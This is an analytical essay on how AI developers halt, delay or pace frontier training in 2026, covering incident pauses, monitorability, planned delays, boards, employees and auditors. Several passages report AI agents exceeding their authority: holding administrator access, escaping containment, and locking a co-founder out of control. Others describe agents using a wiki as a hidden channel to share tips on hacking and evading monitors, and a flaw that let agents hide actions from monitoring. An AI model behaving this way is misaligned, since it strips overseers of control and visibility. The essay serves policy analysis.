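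During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to attack its own research systems, a practice called red-teaming. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few network connections for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of parts of the web instead.

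These findings cast doubt on the standard OpenAI used in August. It had also red-teamed its research environments during the two-week pause, and judged its safeguards good enough to start its largest run on 28 August. A model escaped 23 days later. OpenAI has published nothing showing that the model came from that run, but the escape shows that the earlier testing missed a way out. OpenAI has since reserved substantial compute for continuous red-teaming and included the results in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. This is a stricter condition for restarting, though red-teaming cannot prove that no flaws remain.

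Together, the two-week pause and the September pause stopped RL on OpenAI's leading models for about 25 days, though they may have delayed the company by more or less time than that. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. This is probably true, but OpenAI also has a reason to emphasize it. Business Standard reports that in the same essay, the company called for common standards so that more careful developers would not fall behind.

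Shutting down the research model probably had less effect on OpenAI's products, since the company never planned to release it, but may still have slowed research. Stopping ExploitGym also had a drawback, because OpenAI uses such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. Halting dangerous tests reduces the immediate risk, but if the halt continues while training goes on, the company will know less about the models it is building.

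### Why alarms tend to come late

All five halts in the table came after something had gone wrong. In early July the damage was still confined to OpenAI's systems, but the agents had held administrator access for nine days when an outage forced the company to act. By the time OpenAI stopped the tests later that month, another company had been broken into. The September escape was closer to a near miss. OpenAI says it contained the model's limited access, and it paused training on the date it gives for the incident. That was much faster than in July, when the agents kept their access for 11 days.

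An episode from earlier in the year also fits the pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German-language programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared tips for cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's volunteer moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The moderators could not see into OpenAI's systems, but they were trying to stop the activity weeks before OpenAI's July shutdown.

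The pause on Astra work that began on 7 August is an exception, because it came before any known harm by the model. But the pause was triggered by a capability threshold, not by an alarm about the model's conduct, and OpenAI adopted the pause only weeks after a serious incident with other models. Capability tests can therefore justify stopping earlier than monitoring can, because the model doesn't have to misbehave first.

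If an alert leads staff to pause a run for an hour and fix a problem, the company has little reason to announce it, so the public record may leave out the cases in which monitoring worked best. Even so, OpenAI's own review found enough unauthorised activity that the company notified more than 100 organisations, so many problems were not stopped in time.

### When models become harder to monitor

OpenAI has said that its newer models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. It defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. The agents in July often wrote down what they were doing and why. If later models don't, a monitor will have only their actions to judge, and an action may look harmless on its own.

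Lower monitorability could lead to more halts. Ambiguous reasoning makes it harder for staff to rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, and under OpenAI's rule they should pause if they can't. The company also measures monitorability during training and before deployment, so it could refuse to continue with a model that scores too low, even without an incident. In its November essay, it suggested using monitorability to help decide when a model needs more safeguards.

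Alarms could also fall while dangerous behaviour rises, because monitors raise no alarm for behaviour they miss. In a hypothetical example, a company's models do something dangerous 10 times in a month and its monitors catch 80 percent of cases, so staff receive 8 genuine alarms and miss 2 incidents. If a newer model then does something dangerous 15 times in a month but the monitors catch only 40 percent, staff receive 6 genuine alarms and miss 9 incidents. A month with few alarms is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company knows what share of incidents its monitors miss.

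There is some evidence that monitors can miss a great deal. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, independently investigated the July incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, in a separate review, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

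The result depends largely on what the company does when there is no alarm. If it may continue by default, less monitorable models will be interrupted less often. If it must first show that its monitors would catch dangerous behaviour, a loss of monitorability becomes a reason to stop. OpenAI could test its monitors by planting known examples of misconduct and counting how many they catch. It is already adding automated probes to test whether its controls work. However, planted examples can only cover kinds of misconduct anticipated by its staff or identified by the models they use as testers.

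## Planned delays of training and release

A company can also plan to slow down before its models do any harm, without an incident forcing it to. After the pauses of August 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A planned delay is more predictable than an emergency halt, but it can be just as hard to verify.

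### What a company can postpone

The mildest option is to postpone public release, since the company's researchers can still use the model, even to improve other products. Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic promised for 2024 but did not release that year, may be an example. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished the model but kept it in-house, using it to generate training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during training.

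Postponing internal deployment also keeps the new model from the company's own researchers. They keep using the previous model, so how much research progress is lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. The company still has the new model, though, and can use it as soon as the delay ends.

Postponing the training run has the widest effect of the three delays, because it leaves the company with no new model to use, sell or learn from. If the company postpones pretraining, everything built on the new base model has to wait, including RL, internal use and release. Postponing training is also the only one of the three delays that fully protects the new model's weights from theft, since they don't exist yet.

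### Delays before 2026

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI developments, attributes the delay to general caution about an unfamiliar technology. He calls the concern reasonable at the time, though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. By August, three months before the full release, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

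Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This delay did not prevent a boom in chatbots, which OpenAI set off by launching ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began offering Claude the following March, at first only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

OpenAI similarly waited to release GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023 after months of safety testing and refinement. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February, and Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, but neither matched it, so OpenAI lost little by waiting. OpenAI spent some of those seven months on work that any commercial model needs before release, so not all of that time was a delay.

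Later safety delays were often shorter. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone build biological weapons, so Amodei ordered more tests. These took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. That July, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights for further safety checks and released it the following month.

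### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but made such models generally available only in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access, through Project Glasswing.

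The concern was more specific than it had been with GPT-2. Anthropic said that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Mowshowitz argued that a public release would have given attackers a way into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave defenders the model first, which let them repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool.

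That head start was bound to be temporary. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including water, power and healthcare providers, and warned that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on Anthropic's announcements, notes that despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

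Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by delaying release for four months. That is plausible if the lead is measured by what customers could buy. But Anthropic already had the models and could use them to develop the next ones, so the release delay doesn't imply that its development of new models was delayed at all.

### Meta's Muse

Meta released a model called Muse Spark the day after the Mythos announcement. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed that Meta had delayed another Muse launch by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the delayed product an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent.

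Zuckerberg did not say when the launch was originally planned or what faults Meta fixed. Even if the delay was as long as he says, it affected a product launch, and Meta was probably not leading the field. In April, its Muse Spark model had ranked fourth on an index by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models.

Zuckerberg used the example to argue against a coordinated slowdown. He reasoned that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm, so each company has its own reasons to train at a safe pace. This argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. It gives less reason to postpone a model that works well for its users but helps a few of them attack others, unless the company expects to be held liable.

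### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successors

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI did release a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the release was delayed by 17 to 47 days, depending on the planned date in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers may therefore have waited a few weeks for a better model than the one planned for October.

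Competitors gained ground during the wait. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra fell behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on some coding tests and behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall index. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65.

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. It had held back one model over its behavior, then weeks later released a successor with a higher official risk rating and more safeguards.

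It is unclear how far the extra time fixed the original fault. In a late-November review, Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported that a GPT-6.2 Astra agent had taken over his company's group of agents and locked his co-founder out of his main means of controlling them. One account isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is, but the behaviour closely resembles the problem for which OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

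### Anthropic's next pretraining run

Anthropic's delay in late 2026 affected an earlier stage of development. On 26 October, the company disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new base model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated purpose was to better protect model weights and intellectual property from theft.

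Amodei gave more detail in an essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. He added better alignment as a second reason for the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

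According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is also revising its RL environments and pretraining data to improve its models' alignment, and moving staff to safety work.

Smaller research runs continued. They let a company test data and algorithms at low cost, so the large run may start later but with a better design. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei concedes in a footnote that this work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The company's overall delay will therefore probably be shorter than the postponement.

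Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a broader pause on the general release of new frontier models. Either way, Anthropic did not stop every launch, since it had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

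Anthropic's rivals released new models before January. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in the month when Anthropic had planned to start training, and Mowshowitz found the early verdicts on Google's new Gemini 4 Neon remarkably positive.

### The 14-day rule

Anthropic is also trying out a limit on internal deployment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during this period, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The delay is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successors. Amodei calls the rule a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

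The rule delays development only if researchers would otherwise have used the new model for capability research during those two weeks. If Anthropic had already planned to test the model for 14 days before using it for capability research, the rule would cause no delay. If the tests would have taken 10 days, the rule would delay that research by at most four days.

Even when the rule does bind, work continues with the previous model. If the new model would make capability research *s* times as fast, 14 days with the old one achieve as much as 14/*s* days with the new one. The rule then costs

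14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

In a hypothetical case, a two-week wait before using a new model for research would set a company back about 1.3 days if the model sped up research by 10 percent, and 7 days if it doubled the speed. The wait would therefore delay research more if each new model brought a larger speedup. The company could reduce the loss by spending the two weeks on work that gains little from the new model.

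Compliance depends on a distinction between alignment work and capabilities work that is hard to enforce. For example, using a new model to repair faulty RL environments may make the next model both better aligned and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself, and that Amodei's essay mentions no one who would check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies a similar problem with a proposed limit on risk, which auditors could enforce only if they could tell when AI systems were automating AI research.

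The rule would still give safety researchers up to two weeks with the strongest model before their colleagues could use it to build a stronger one. That might reduce risk even if the rule did not delay the next model.

### Would the delays have happened anyway?

A sceptic can argue that a company planning a delay would have waited even without a safety concern or, separately, that it lost little by waiting. Schedules do slip for reasons other than safety. In late 2024, for example, Amodei stopped giving a date for Claude 3.5 Opus, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason.

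| Delay | Original date | Possible reason besides safety | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None published | Too little computing power to serve the public | About four months without general sales |
| Meta's Muse | None published | Ordinary engineering problems | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October, according to press reports | An agent that exceeds its authority is a poor product | Rivals overtook OpenAI's best public model on some measures |
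| Anthropic's pretraining run | November, made public only after the decision to delay | A natural gap between large runs | None until the next model would have been ready |

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that scarce computing power probably also shaped the Mythos decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with some outside agent software, and its service was having outages. The shortage probably contributed to the decision, but Anthropic also gave Glasswing partners $100 million in usage credits, which suggests that saving computing power was not its only aim.

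The evidence for the pretraining delay is better. Anthropic disclosed the delay in a prospectus before the planned month of training had begun, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something, but it points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when the run starts.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. Neither could point to a training schedule that would settle the question.

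Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's products kept arriving on time, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic had pretrained those models before the delay. Postponing a run in November affects the models that would have followed months later, so any setback will appear in 2027. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rise does not settle whether the delay hurt the company, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

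The delay may have been genuine and still done relatively little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, and suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind because they could no longer copy American models as easily. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks with less fear of losing its position than a year earlier.

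Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not pace itself without the rest of the industry, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. The pretraining delay counts against the strongest version of that reading, since Anthropic did not make it conditional on rivals doing the same. After the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took the more mixed view that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into its choices by pressures that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than the announcement was, because the company will have to judge whether its safeguards are good enough while a delayed run is waiting to start.

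## Safety teams, boards and employees

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer will make Anthropic's decision in January. The company gave the officer's post in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. Anyone else at the company who thinks the run should be delayed has a few options, but someone can overrule each of them.

| Way to slow the company | What it can hold up | Who can overrule it |
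|---|---|---|
| A required sign-off | A release, or work on a model past a threshold | Senior management, unless the board backs the refusal |
| Control of chips and staff | Any project that needs them | The executives who allocate them |
| The board's authority | Any decision by management, because the board can replace the chief executive | Whoever elects the directors, and in practice staff and investors who threaten to leave |
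| Resigning or speaking out | Work that depends on the person who leaves | Management, which can hire a replacement |

OpenAI's leaders can reject a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can then reverse their decision. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's reorganisation on terms that let this committee halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. The terms do not necessarily let the committee halt the work behind the release.

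Safety staff without a veto depend on persuading someone who has one. The extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went ahead because Amodei ordered them.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

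That was a large promise for 2023, but it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the company added chips. If its stock of chips had grown tenfold, the share would have fallen to 2 percent. Even so, the pledge could have slowed capability research a little, since chips running alignment experiments can't also train stronger models.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI has not published how much compute it provided. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, describing the change as a way to integrate their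 work more deeply across the company.

The team had two prominent leaders, one of them a co-founder, and a public promise of chips. But the promise had no published delivery schedule, and nobody outside management was responsible for enforcing it. The executives who allocated compute could therefore break it by turning down the team's requests.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its small mission alignment team. Neither team controlled training runs, so disbanding them did not remove any power to slow development. The loss of a named team also does not prove that a company does less safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI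 gave safety research a head start, a priority the Superalignment team had struggled to get.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Sutskever had also sat on the board that tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

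OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not keep the company together afterwards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

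There is little evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman to slow AI development. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That would have made it harder for the board to judge safety, even if no particular model was in dispute.

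The episode does show that dismissing a chief executive to stop a model would not produce a lasting halt unless enough staff accepted it. Employees could take their knowledge to a company willing to continue, and they may have financial reasons to want the work to go on. In 2023 many OpenAI employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

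Anthropic gave control of its board to people who do not profit from the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would first choose one of five directors and eventually three. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it.

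The Trust kept this power when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it now elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control most other votes through a company called Founder LLC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's single share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Founder LLC therefore has the largest say over the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Public investors could not replace either group of directors, even if they all voted the same way.

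This protects a cautious decision from shareholders better than an ordinary company structure would. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt them financially. The founders also have a financial interest in the company. Financial Express puts Amodei's holding after the listing at about 237 million shares, worth roughly $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November. However, the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

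The Trust can't stop a training run itself, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss Amodei directly either. If the trustees wanted a halt that he opposed, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to order the halt or dismiss him. The order would go to a management team whose chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect are founders.

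The board also has the kind of safety and risk committee that the White House Accord asks signatories to have. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they will rely on staff or outside experts to tell them when a model is dangerous.

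Shareholders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing, the founders' votes would count heavily towards the supermajority.

There is no public case of the Trust removing a director or blocking a model. Trustees may have influenced decisions in private, and directors may be more cautious because the Trust can replace them. But unlike OpenAI's old board, the Trust has never had to test its power against opposition from the chief executive and most of the staff.

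### Employees who speak out

Employees can warn the public only if they are free to talk and can bear the consequences. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred large developers from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't require a company to stop development in response to a report.

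A much larger group signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", launched on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,300. Amodei and his co-founders Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who was by then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

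The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but stressed that it concerned preparations for later coordination. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers reasoned that no company or country can slow development alone.

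The letter had strong support from company leaders, but a signature, even a chief executive's, did not commit the company to anything. OpenAI came closest to endorsing the letter as a company when Altman said that it had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence of what people in the industry fear, but weaker evidence of employees restraining their employers. The July 2026 signers made no threat and did not ask their employers to give anything up, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 and got what they wanted within days.

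Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he gave up that equity but still held equity in OpenAI.

Coxon objected to the race rather than to particular misconduct. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he thought a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, and that he urged researchers to consider whether they were willing to launch advanced RL runs without fully understanding the resulting systems.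 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until he resigned in February, was more critical of life inside the company, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was there to let values govern actions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone in his position can still argue against a training run from inside the company, which Coxon can no longer do. If the most worried people leave, those who remain may also be less inclined to object.

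One departure from a pretraining team is unlikely to delay a model noticeably. Any larger effect would come through publicity, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after the post. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) places the resignation just before the industry leaders' statements, but the timing doesn't show that it caused them. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had told White House officials that development needed pacing, so the resignation probably added urgency to a position both men held.

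### Recruits as messengers

Amodei believes that employees also influence companies they never join. In his November essay, he says that many people came to Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is one part of what he calls the Race to the Top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had earlier described the aim as getting companies to compete on safety.

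The mechanism is plausible, because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers and would want to know why they lose them. But Amodei has an interest in the claim being believed, and he gives no company, practice or date to check. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei's request makes this worse, because new employees are passing on a message their new boss asked for.

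Independent evidence supports parts of this account. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That suggests engineers find Anthropic attractive, but the reason could be pay, growth or products rather than safety. Companies also copy each other's safety practices. Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators soon after Amodei announced it, but he was responding to a public essay, and recruits had hardly had time to influence him. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, but governments were also asking for them.

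A proper test would compare records of why candidates declined offers with the dates when the companies they rejected changed their practices. Even a positive result would not show that recruits slow development, because the practices that spread might be ones that take little time, and hiring the best researchers makes Anthropic faster. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

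### Moving staff into safety work

A company can slow its own development more directly by moving existing staff to safety work. According to Mathur, by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post considered these moves a real sacrifice in addition to the six-week delay.

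Whether moving people slows capability research more than hiring new safety staff depends partly on who gets the chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers, and the speed of their research is proportional to

√(researchers × chips).

The table shows how much longer a year's worth of capability research would then take.

| Change | Capability research keeps all its chips | A tenth of its chips go to safety work |
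|---|---|---|
| Hire 100 safety staff from outside | No delay | 20 days |
| Move 100 capability researchers to safety | 20 days | 41 days |

The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why headcount alone is a poor guide. Hiring new safety staff can slow capability research as much as transferring capability researchers does, if the new staff get chips that capability research would otherwise use. Without chips, as the Superalignment team found, safety staff may be unable to do much safety work or slow capability research much. Transferred staff also already know how the company trains its models, so they can start useful safety work sooner than most outsiders could.

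The loss could be smaller than the table shows if Anthropic hired replacements. Its pretraining staff also have less to do while the next large run is on hold, so the effects of the transfer and the delay partly overlap. AI systems may also be taking over some of the work. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of a year earlier, largely because of AI. If a transfer slowed that research by 5 percent, it would still proceed at about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

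The loss could also be larger than the table suggests, because the formula treats all researchers alike. A senior team leader who chooses which experiments to run may be much harder to replace than someone who carries them out, particularly once AI can run more of the experiments. Anthropic has not published how many capability researchers remain or whether chips moved with the staff. Without that information, the transfer is better evidence that Anthropic shifted towards safety work than that its AI development slowed.

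## External auditors and embedded evaluators

An outsider with access to Anthropic's staffing and compute records could tell whether moving staff slowed the company's research, and whether its postponed training run really starts no earlier than January. Few outsiders have had such access. Most have tested models rather than audited the companies that make them.

A model test shows what a model can do under particular conditions, such as whether it can write a working attack on a piece of software. An audit of a company's practices checks whether the company does what it claims, such as running the tests it reported, following its own release rules or keeping to a pause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover internal deployment, security and decision-making, because a model can do harm without reaching customers. For example, a test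 of OpenAI's products before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### From appointment to publication

In a voluntary assessment, the company chooses the assessor and may also pay for the work. METR, which has assessed more frontier models than most assessors, does not accept payment for risk assessments, but it does accept free model access and computing credits. Individual donors, foundations and public bodies fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Other assessors have closer business ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed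 at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

The company and the assessor then agree on how much access and time the assessor will get. With the least access, the assessor sends prompts to the model and reads its answers. With more access, the assessor can also switch off safety filters, read the model's chain of thought, see internal documents and interview staff. In early 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

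Giving outside evaluators deep access also creates risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The tests can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside cyber evaluators work with models whose safeguards Anthropic has reduced, and that cyber tests reward models for persistence and for working around obstacles. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in the summer and has since resumed them with stricter security practices for its partners.

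The public's access to information depends on who controls the report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and judging the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the models, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

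Nobody then has to act on the findings, unless the company has promised to or a law requires it.

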